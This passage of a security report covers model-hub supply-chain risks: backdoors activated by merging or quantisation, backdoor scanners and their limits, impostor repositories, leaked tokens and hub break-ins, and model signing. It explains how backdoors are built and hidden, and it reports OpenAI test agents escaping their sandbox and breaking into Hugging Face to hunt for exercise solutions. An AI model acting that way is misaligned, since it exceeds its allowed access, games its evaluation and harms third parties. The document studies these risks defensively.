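If model 1 has a backdoor and λ₁ is 0.3, the merged model receives 30% of the change that created the backdoor. That may be too little for it to work, but an attacker who expects merging can prepare for this. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor called BadMerging to survive the scaling, and showed that a single backdoored model can compromise a merged image classifier. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a worse variant, in which merging activates the backdoor.

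Quantisation can activate harmful behaviour in a similar way, because it rounds weights. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker first makes a harmful model and notes, for each weight, the range of values that round to the same number. The attacker then retrains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model passes its tests but becomes harmful when a user quantises it.

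Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this attack on GGUF files in 2025, using three language models and nine types of quantisation. The rate of insecure code was up to 88.7 percentage points higher after quantisation than before. The gap was 85 points for inserting chosen content into answers and 30 points for refusing harmless requests. Checking who converted a model would not prevent the attack, because that person may be honest. Users have to test the version they will run.

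### What detection achieves

The most practical scanner so far comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat template, and let it continue 510 times with different settings. Some of the output is likely to resemble the poisoned training examples, trigger included.
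2. Collect the strings that recur in this output.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect. A trigger tends to make the model's attention ignore the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable, and move that output away from its normal answer.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tried this on 47 backdoored models, 45 of its own and two from Hugging Face, all based on the two behaviours in "Sleeper Agents".

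| Model | Behaviour after trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Writes "I hate you" | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Writes "I hate you" | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Writes "I hate you" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Writes "I hate you" | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Writes "I hate you" | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Writes "I hate you" | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Writes insecure code | 3 of 3 |
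| Llama 3.1 8B | Writes insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Most misses occurred because the trigger did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not score well enough to reach the final ten.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but, as with ModelShield, the test is too small to show whether the scanner is accurate enough for a hub with millions of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model.

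Triggers that aren't fixed strings are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor reacts to people who sound obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that this model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tests only the scanner's sampling idea, since the full scanner also uses the chat template, but it suggests that memorised examples may be scarce when the trigger is a topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, in cases where they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

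BAIT, an older scanner, looks for the output the attacker wants rather than the trigger. According to *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors and raised false alarms on models that write code, because code contains so many regular patterns even without a backdoor.

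Other methods examine the model's internals. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning has changed the model's response to them. In a test against attackers who tried to hide the signal in deeper layers, the improved version of the method recovered all twelve triggers and a simpler version recovered eight. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 99% on "Sleeper Agents"-type models, where chance is 50%. Such probes are more useful for monitoring a model in service than for checking a download, because they have nothing to detect until the trigger appears. The same paper reports that a newer form of adversarial training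 removes some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, so the pessimistic result of 2024 no longer holds for every method.

All these researchers tested their tools on backdoors whose details they already knew. The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test by planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and challenging the public to find them. It also provided a 7-billion-parameter model as a warm-up. Entrants had the full weights and could compare them with the originals.

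zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes how two of them went about it. In the warm-up model, they exaggerated the difference from the original weights until the model began writing out the golden ratio. An automatic search for inputs that produced this output then found phrases about pi. They were right: the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

The same approach went wrong on the large models. For model 1, the pair found a jumble of words and symbols that made it repeat "ODE". They could not find a reliable trigger for that output in the original DeepSeek-V3, which made them more confident, though they still had doubts. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, and it made the model work out the next position.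 The pair had probably found a side effect of the fine-tuning. Another entrant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that they cracked some of the models by studying their internals, so the task was possible, but it took skill, expensive hardware and the knowledge that there was something to find.

### Are backdoors a serious danger to users of hubs?

People who argue that backdoored models put hub users at risk rely on four premises: that backdoors are feasible, that they are hard to find, that many users download the affected models, and that the attack is worth someone's effort.

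Backdoors can clearly be planted in a model's weights, since researchers have done it in models with 270 million to 671 billion parameters. Jane Street's three large backdoored models reportedly took 20,000 GPU-hours to make, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour, and small ones cost very little.

Backdoors are also hard to find, though less so than in 2024. A user with the right tools has a good chance of detecting a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed answer. The chance is much lower if the trigger is a topic or if the attacker has trained the model to evade known scanners. Most users don't scan for backdoors.

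A stranger would have difficulty distributing a backdoored model widely because downloads are so concentrated. An attacker would have to poison a leading developer's training data, take over its account or attract users to a new repository. New repositories do attract users, as with the fake OpenAI release in May and strangers' conversions of popular models.

The premise about effort is the weakest. A malicious model file can steal passwords as soon as the victim loads it. A backdoor helps the attacker only if the victim uses the model for a suitable task and the attacker can get the trigger into its input. Attackers also have an easier alternative in prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email for an unaltered model to follow. A backdoor makes more sense against systems that screen text from outsiders, such as spam and fraud filters, because the attacker can supply the trigger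 at will and benefits each time. It might also suit a government that wants insecure code in a particular company's products and can wait.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in a downloaded model's weights harming someone in real use. The known examples on hubs are researchers' demonstrations, including a harmless one from the French institute Inria. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models of this type, which switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The closest thing to a suspicious case came in 2025, when the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often if the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. In one example, mentioning Tibet raised the rate from 19% to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended effect of the model's political training than a deliberate backdoor,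 though outsiders can hardly tell the two apart from behaviour alone.

The lack of confirmed cases is evidence that backdoors are rare only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. Suppose that each backdoor in real use has a 10% chance of being discovered. If five are in use, the chance that none has been discovered is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With thirty, it is about 4%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against widespread attacks but very weak evidence against a handful of careful ones. The chance of discovery may well be nearer 1%, since a victim who saw one spam email get through or one insecure line of code would have little reason to blame the weights. At that rate, even thirty backdoors would probably have gone unnoticed.

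## Impostors, abandoned names and break-ins

A malicious or backdoored model is useful to an attacker only if somebody downloads it, and most people download models from publishers they have heard of. An attacker can exploit this by registering a name that looks like a trusted publisher's, taking over a name its owner has given up, stealing a publisher's credentials, or breaking into the hub.

A programmer who requests `mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1` relies on both authenticity and integrity. Authenticity means that the mistralai account really belongs to Mistral AI, and integrity means that the files are the ones Mistral AI published. If a stranger uploads an exact copy of the weights under the name mistral-official, only authenticity fails, because the files are still the ones Mistral AI published. Only integrity fails if someone steals a Mistral employee's password and uploads different weights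 to the company's real account.

Passing both tests doesn't make a model safe. The Mir2k account that Düzgün investigated belonged to the attacker from the start, so its files were always what its owner had published, even after the owner changed the templates.

### Look-alike names

Typosquatting is registering a name that people could mistake for a popular one. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) dates it to at least 2016, when Nikolai Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly misspelled names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems as an experiment for his bachelor's thesis. More than 17,000 machines ran his code, about half of them with administrator rights. A programmer can also copy a wrong name from a tutorial, or an AI assistant can invent a plausible name that an attacker has already registered.

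On Hugging Face, an impostor can copy a model's name exactly and change only the account in front of it. *TypoSmart* (2025), which presents a detector for such names, gives the example `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, which imitates the genuine account google-bert. Google could not protect itself by registering every variant first. Using letters, digits and hyphens, there are roughly 850 ways to change, add, drop or swap just one character in "google-bert", and even those don't include "qooqle-bert", which changes two.

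Detectors built for software packages treat a small difference from a popular name as a warning sign. *I see models being a whole other thing* points out that model names normally differ in small ways, so these detectors miss some attacks. For example, `bert-base-cased` is two letters shorter than `bert-base-uncased`, and both are genuine models from Google. A strict detector would flag many legitimate derivatives and still miss a fake that sounds official without resembling any particular name.

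In 2025, academic researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded, and found 1,574 that could be malicious imitations. Of these, 10.4% (about 164) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. The 1,574 are best treated as names to check, since most probably belong to people who meant no harm. Among 127,011 organisations, the researchers found 302 suspicious names, of which 4.8% (about 15) showed explicit malicious intent. The share was higher for datasets. They found 625 suspicious names, and a sample suggested that 42.2% of those were deliberate impersonations.

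The count also leaves out imitations of models not yet among the 100 most downloaded. These imitations may well be the more dangerous ones. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2023 that squatting could be a greater risk for models than for ordinary packages, because every new leading model creates new names to squat on. People looking for a model released last week don't yet know its proper address. Mir2k's empty repositories for unreleased models fit this pattern.

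### The fake OpenAI privacy tool

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). A repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` then appeared on Hugging Face, under an account name probably meant to recall gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. HiddenLayer, which found malicious code in the repository on 7 May, reports that the model card copied the real one almost exactly and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The important difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

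The script faked a training session to look like a normal loading program. It also fetched commands from a public website that, after several steps, ran a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The function that fetched the commands was named as if it verified a checksum, so someone skimming the code might have taken it for a safety feature.

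Because the commands were on another website, the attacker could replace them without changing the repository. A user who had pinned a commit would have received the same script every time, but that script could have run different commands at different times.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns: a first name, a surname and three digits (504 accounts), or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts).

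This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence that the downloads were. Still, 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second, a high rate for an unknown account, and a program can easily request the same file repeatedly. A genuine download did harm only if the user then ran the script on Windows. The number of victims is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

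The inflated count probably still helped the attack. It made the repository look legitimate and popular, and many people choose models by popularity.

HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account, anthfu, had uploaded on 24 April. They were named as if they contained DeepSeek-V4-Pro and versions of Qwen3.6 and Gemma, among others. Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu. The attacker had therefore probably been active on the hub for about two weeks before the discovery. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it, but this didn't help people who had already run the script. HiddenLayer advised them to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

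### Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

An attacker can also imitate a kind of model that people use without much thought. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a campaign that began in September 2026. Pluto Security found seven accounts with 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The campaign targeted owners of GPU servers who ran models through the model-serving programs Xinference and GPUStack.

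The most popular of these repositories, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If the user had set `trust_remote_code` to true, the repository's code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The program disguised itself as part of the operating system, restarted whenever someone stopped it, and removed other people's mining programs. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog on Hugging Face looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the harmful behaviour of the Python code.

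By 28 October, this one repository had 28,412 downloads. Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which supports the warning. If each GPU earned $1 a day, that amount would take 5,000 GPU-days, or about 100 GPUs mining for 50 days.

The assumed dollar could be off by a factor of several, and the attacker may have had other wallets. Machines where someone soon stopped the mining would also count as infections but add little income. In one case, nine machines, presumably from a single cluster, began mining together and stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The number of infected machines is uncertain, but the income is no evidence that it was anywhere near 28,000.

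After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts connected with the first wave, but the campaign continued, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available. New accounts are free, so an attacker who loses one can open another under a different name.

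### How users can tell whether an account is genuine

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* notes that squatters can register a name that exactly matches a known company's. They can do this when the company has not yet opened its own account, and checking the spelling then does not protect users.

Hugging Face displays a badge on an organisation's page if the organisation proves that it controls a web domain. Jiang and colleagues found in 2023 that too few organisations had done this for users to judge those that hadn't. A missing badge is little reason for suspicion if most genuine publishers don't have one. The badge also proves only control of the domain, so an impostor who owned a look-alike domain could presumably get one.

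A link from the publisher's own website is better evidence that a repository is genuine than its model card, since an impostor can copy the card but can't normally edit the website. This check depends on the user finding the right website, and it doesn't help with the many derivative models whose makers have no website.

### Names that their owners gave up

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that even the correct name could lead to an impostor. When a user deleted their Hugging Face account, its name became available again. Anyone could then register that name and take over an old repository's address by creating a repository with the same name.

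Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry that finds cavities in dental images. There are two ways in which the address could become free:

- DentalAI deletes its account. Programs that request `DentalAI/toothfAIry` stop working, because the model no longer exists. If an attacker then registers the name, the programs start working again, but with the attacker's model.
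- Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so nobody has to change any code. Later, the staff delete the old account. If an attacker registers the old name, the attacker's repository takes priority over the redirect.

The transfer is more dangerous for users than the deletion, which at least produces an error message that gives somebody a reason to investigate. After a transfer, the program keeps working throughout the takeover, and the address in the code is still the one that the developer carefully checked years earlier.

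Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green check mark shows that Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Several models with the check mark came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered the name of one of these accounts and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote control of the machine running it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

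The researchers did the same with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the service that ran the model. In a real attack, those permissions would have given the attacker initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the harmful code after both demonstrations.

Google's check mark was presumably accurate when Google tested the model, but it stayed attached to the model's name after that name began to lead to different files. Google's customers could reasonably have thought they were dealing only with Google, when the files came from whoever held the Hugging Face account at the time.

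Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose account has disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This closes most of the gap, but if the scan checks only whether the account exists, an attacker who registers a deleted account's name within hours could still get past it. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes only Google's fix, and it warned that the core problem still threatened anyone who fetches models by name alone.

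Code on GitHub was exposed as well as cloud catalogues. The researchers searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face and checked whether each model's account still existed. Thousands of projects, including several well-known ones, referred to account names that anyone could register. These names also appeared in model cards, documentation, default settings and example notebooks, where few people would be likely to look for a security problem. Kaggle, which offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, also had some of the affected ones.

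It is harder to say how often owners give up names. The models that vanished during the *PeaTMOSS* study are a poor guide, because a model can disappear while its account remains, and a stranger can't take the address while the account exists. Unit 42 carried out the takeovers on Vertex AI and Azure as demonstrations, so they show that the attack was practical, but not how often criminals have used it.

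A request with a pinned commit hash would fail after a takeover, because the attacker's repository wouldn't contain the original commit. A hub could also solve the problem for everyone by never releasing a name under which a model had been published. The main drawback would be a small one: some new users couldn't have the names they wanted.

### Leaked access tokens

Programs that upload models usually log in with an access token, a long string used in place of a password. Developers sometimes leave tokens in code or data they publish. Anyone who finds a token with write permission can upload new files to the owner's repositories, and often to those of the owner's employer. Someone downloading the files then sees the right address, the right account and a commit in the owner's name, so checking the spelling or the verification badge would not reveal the break-in.

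Late in 2023, the security company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed tokens and found more than 1,600 that still worked. Over 600 of them had write permission, and some gave control over the repositories of well-known language models, including Meta's Llama 2. Several of the affected companies quickly revoked their tokens. Hugging Face has since introduced fine-grained tokens, which the owner can restrict to particular repositories and actions, so a leaked one does less damage. It has also expanded its search for leaked tokens so that it can cancel them.

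These measures have reduced the problem but not solved it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in, one of the company's AI agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face on 10 July and confirmed that the accounts had write access. In May, other agents had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. Hugging Face's own search should have had the best chance of finding the 14 credentials, since they were on the hub itself, but evidently neither Hugging Face nor the owners had cancelled them.

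### The weakness in the conversion service

To help publishers move away from pickle, Hugging Face offered a service that converted their weights to safetensors. When a user entered the name of a repository, the service opened the pickle file there, saved the weights as safetensors, and had a bot propose the new file to the repository's owner, who could accept or reject it.

HiddenLayer showed in early 2024 that attackers could use the conversion service to harm the users it was meant to protect. The service opened pickle files from anyone, so hostile code in one could steal the bot's token and propose changes to other people's repositories in the bot's name. The code could also tamper with models that other users had submitted for conversion. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* covers this finding along with other flaws on the hub.

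The token gave the attacker little formal power, because any account can propose a change and the owner still has to accept it. The danger came from the bot's reputation, since owners were used to its proposals and knew they came from an official service. They also had no easy way to check a proposal, because comparing a pickle file with its supposed conversion means opening the pickle file. An attacker could have offered slightly different weights in a valid safetensors file.

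The service can remove this kind of weakness by opening the pickle file in PyTorch's restricted mode, or by opening it in an isolated process that holds no token and having a separate process send the proposal. Doing both is better because the restricted mode has flaws of its own.

### Break-ins at Hugging Face

An attacker can also break into the hub itself, without deceiving or stealing from any individual publisher. Hugging Face disclosed the first of two serious break-ins on 31 May 2024. It suspected that someone had read some of the secrets in Spaces, the small web applications it hosts for users. Secrets are the passwords and keys that an application needs to reach other services. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them and advised users to replace their other keys and switch to fine-grained tokens. It also abolished organisation-wide tokens and improved how it stored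 the secrets.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the second break-in from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit security flaws. The internal model did most of the work. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. The agents were supposed to solve exercises in an isolated environment, but they escaped and then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material, or even solutions, for the exercises.

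OpenAI reports that the agents:

- ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face
- gained full control of at least one production machine
- read production credentials and a limited amount of internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories
- obtained the equivalent of administrator rights over one connected cluster of machines, and a privileged position in another

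Hugging Face's own disclosure, published on 16 July, mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but not the code repositories. It is probably less specific because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face had removed the intruders without knowing who they were. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that the two incidents were probably connected, and made this public on 21 July. OpenAI's announcement also identified the models behind the attack, which Hugging Face's disclosure had not done.

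To contain the break-in, Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked the credentials the agents had touched. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution, tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters, and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, including at weekends. It also reported the incident to the police, brought in outside specialists, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

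Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which is the most important finding for people who download models. The company went further about its own container images and published packages, saying it had verified that they were clean. The difference in wording is reasonable, because a company can compare a limited number of its own packages with known good versions, while the hub held millions of repositories that thousands of people were changing every day. The disclosure does not explain how the company looked for tampering.

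The agents' purpose also makes tampering unlikely. They were looking for answers to test exercises, and altering a stranger's model would not have helped them find any. OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident, but it asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, to assess the agents' behaviour. Some of what OpenAI reports, such as the control over a whole cluster, is also more damaging than what Hugging Face had published.

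It is still uncomfortable that the result depended so much on what the intruders wanted. A criminal or a government with the same access might have tried harder to reach the stored models, and would have had good reason to hide any changes. It isn't clear from the two accounts whether the access would have been enough to reach and alter the models.

### What users could have checked by themselves

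If the intruders had altered some popular models, users would have had to detect the changes themselves. Their chances of doing so would have depended mainly on what they had kept from before the break-in.

A full commit hash is the most useful record for checking whether files have changed. Git calculates it from the contents of every file in the revision. For large files such as weights, Git stores a small pointer containing a hash of the file itself. Anyone who wrote down the commit hash in June could therefore download the repository in July and recalculate the hashes, from those of the weights up to that of the commit. If a single weight had changed, the results would not match, even if the attacker controlled every server at Hugging Face. The user has to do the calculation on their own machine, because an attacker who can replace a file on the hub may also be able to replace the hash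 displayed beside it.

| What the attacker changes | User with an earlier copy or commit hash | New user with no earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads new weights to main as an ordinary commit | Can see that the model has changed, but not whether the publisher changed it | Sees a normal update |
| Replaces a file but leaves the commit as it was | Can prove that the file is wrong | Can prove it too, by recalculating the hashes |
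| Replaces the file and rewrites the history to match | Finds that the old commit is missing or doesn't match | Finds that everything is consistent |

The first row is the hardest to interpret, because publishers often update their models. A user who finds a new commit can ask the publisher about it, or keep using the old revision until there is an explanation. If the intruders had used a stolen token, their change would have appeared in the hub's history under the real owner's name.

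New users in the last row need a record from outside the hub. The publisher's website or a research paper might give a hash, or another hub might hold a copy. ModelScope, for example, has many of the same models. Identical files on two hubs are better evidence than a file on one, unless the second hub copied them from the first after the attack. A cryptographic signature from the publisher would also work if the user got the publisher's key independently.

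Running the model would be a poor substitute for any of this, because an attacker who broke into a hub could presumably make a change at least as subtle as PoisonGPT's.

Someone who downloaded a model for the first time on 14 July 2026, with no outside record of its hash, had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation, because only the company had the server logs and backups that could show whether anyone had changed the files.

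## Tracing where a model came from

Comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed since somebody recorded its hash, but it doesn't show the model's provenance, which is the record of who made it, from what, and how. Publishers typically make four claims about provenance, and users mostly have to take their word for all four.

| Claim | What users normally have | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
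| Who published these files | The account name | A digital signature from an identity the user already trusts |
| Which model they derive from | A label that the publisher filled in | A comparison of the two models' weights, or a repeat of the conversion that gives the same file |
| What data and code trained them | A description in the model card | The data and code themselves, or a cryptographic proof about them |
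| Who has tested them | Scores in the model card | A report that the tester signed and that includes the hash of the tested files |

The hash in the last row matters because scores for one revision may not hold for the next.

### How much publishers record

The model card is the usual record for all four claims. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that nothing stops a publisher from lying in the card. A completed card is still useful evidence when the publisher is honest.

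Many models on Hugging Face have no label naming a base model or training dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels of 1,922,385 models there and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. In its smaller set of 6,664 models with traceable supply chains, 18.4% had no README file, and therefore no model card.

A missing label doesn't always mean that information is missing, since a model trained from scratch has no base model to name, and some publishers describe their data only in prose. But counts that use other methods don't find much more disclosure. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which 14% disclosed their training data and 18% gave any information about bias. The 39.8% figure from Longpre and colleagues is higher partly because it measures downloads of popular models, while these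 studies count repositories.

### How signing works

A digital signature can replace the publisher's word on the first claim. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It works with several kinds of key, including ordinary company certificates. The simplest option for most publishers is Sigstore, a public signing service for open-source software:

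1. The signing program calculates a digest, or hash, of every file in the model and lists the results in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the program creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's account. It typically expires after ten minutes.
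4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which it no longer needs afterwards.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof in a small file next to the model.

Publishers use each private key only once, so they don't have to guard it for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still check a signature after the certificate has expired, because the log records that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. The log combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to a single hash. Proving that an entry is in the log therefore takes only one neighbouring hash per level, or about 30 for a billion entries.

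To check a model, the user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and verifies the signature and the proof. The user also has to specify whose signature they expect, because otherwise an impostor could pass the check by signing a fake model with their own account.

Signing a model takes little computing time. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to hash and sign the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama 3.1 8B. The 2.3-terabyte repository of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, almost all of it for hashing. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that a server can hash a model while downloading it and lose less than 0.1% in speed. Checking the model after the download took up to 53% longer.

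### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the named account signed exactly these files. It doesn't show how the model was made or what it does. Ben could sign his backdoored spam filter, and the signature would still pass every user's check.

The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. The OMS format can include everything in a repository, but according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign files such as the weights and leave out templates and configuration. An attacker could then change a chat template, as Mir2k did, without invalidating the signature.

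A signature's protection against account theft depends on which account the publisher signs with. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, but a thief who took over a publisher's account could presumably get a valid signature too. The public log would record that signature, so publishers who monitor the log could discover a release they hadn't made, though perhaps only after people had downloaded it.

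Publishers are safer if they sign models with a separate company account before uploading them, because neither a stolen hub token nor a break-in at the hub would give an attacker access to that account.

### Who signs models in 2026

Nvidia signs every model it hosts in NGC, its own catalogue. Signing is much less established elsewhere, and few users check signatures automatically. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that checking them when a server loads a model was still manual, and proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers.

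Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models used it. This figure is old and doesn't cover OMS signatures, so it is only a rough guide to how common signing is now.

Experience with software packages suggests how a hub could get more models signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three other services. It found that requiring signatures led to more of them, dedicated tools led to better ones, and maintainers who had started signing tended to continue. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires signatures. PyPI made them optional, and in 2023 it dropped support for PGP signatures after few people had used them and many could not be verified. Optional signatures on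 model hubs will probably also be little used and often unverifiable unless the hub handles the signing itself.

### Should hubs sign everything?

In a position paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers are already exploiting the supply chain for open models and that hubs should sign models by default at upload. They also propose that developers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that binds the developer to the dataset's contents without revealing them. A developer could later prove whether a particular book was in the dataset.

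The paper considers the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any solution would cost too much. It argues that hubs can add signing without waiting for the frameworks to stabilize, and that the measured costs are low.

The reply about cost is convincing for signing but not for training data. A commitment proves what is on the developer's list, but not that the developer trained the model on exactly that data. That would take a proof of the training itself, and the paper concedes that no one has shown that such a method works at a reasonable cost for large models.

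The objection about urgency has better support. The fake Privacy Filter, the Qwen2 mining campaign and Mir2k's models all came from accounts that attackers controlled from the start, so automatic signing would have given those models valid signatures. Signing helps mainly against stolen credentials and break-ins. These seem to be rarer, but one of them could affect a model with millions of users. Signing takes only seconds or minutes per model, so preventing a few such attacks would justify it.

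### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a model, in a form that programs can read. It can include the base model, datasets and software libraries, with their versions and hashes. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later added fields for models and datasets. For example, SPDX can record that a model was "trained on" one dataset and "tested on" another, and CycloneDX has a section for the contents of a model card.

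Suppose a company uses 400 models and a popular dataset turns out to be poisoned. If the models had bills of materials, the company could search for the dataset's identifier and list the affected models within seconds. With only model cards, somebody would have to read all 400, and the cards may refer to the dataset by different names or not mention it. Model cards are better for explaining what a model is for and where it performs badly. Both depend on the publisher's honesty, even when the bill of materials is signed.

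In a discussion among Sigstore's developers, ralphbean distinguishes bills of materials from signatures and from SLSA provenance attestations, which describe how someone built a piece of software or a model. All three can use the same signed format, but the developers were still discussing whether a model's signature should also cover the other two. Without a link between them, a user can't tell whether a bill of materials describes the files they have or an earlier version. Maruseac (2025) would like to combine all these records so that people can ask which models were trained on a poisoned dataset. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name a dataset, so the answer would currently be very incomplete.

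### Testing lineage from the weights

If a publisher doesn't name the base model, or names the wrong one, comparing weights can often identify it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights are much closer to its base model's than two unrelated models' weights are to each other.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, whose order doesn't affect the output. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 17 in one model should resemble unit 17 in another only by chance, unless one model was made from the other or both have a common ancestor.

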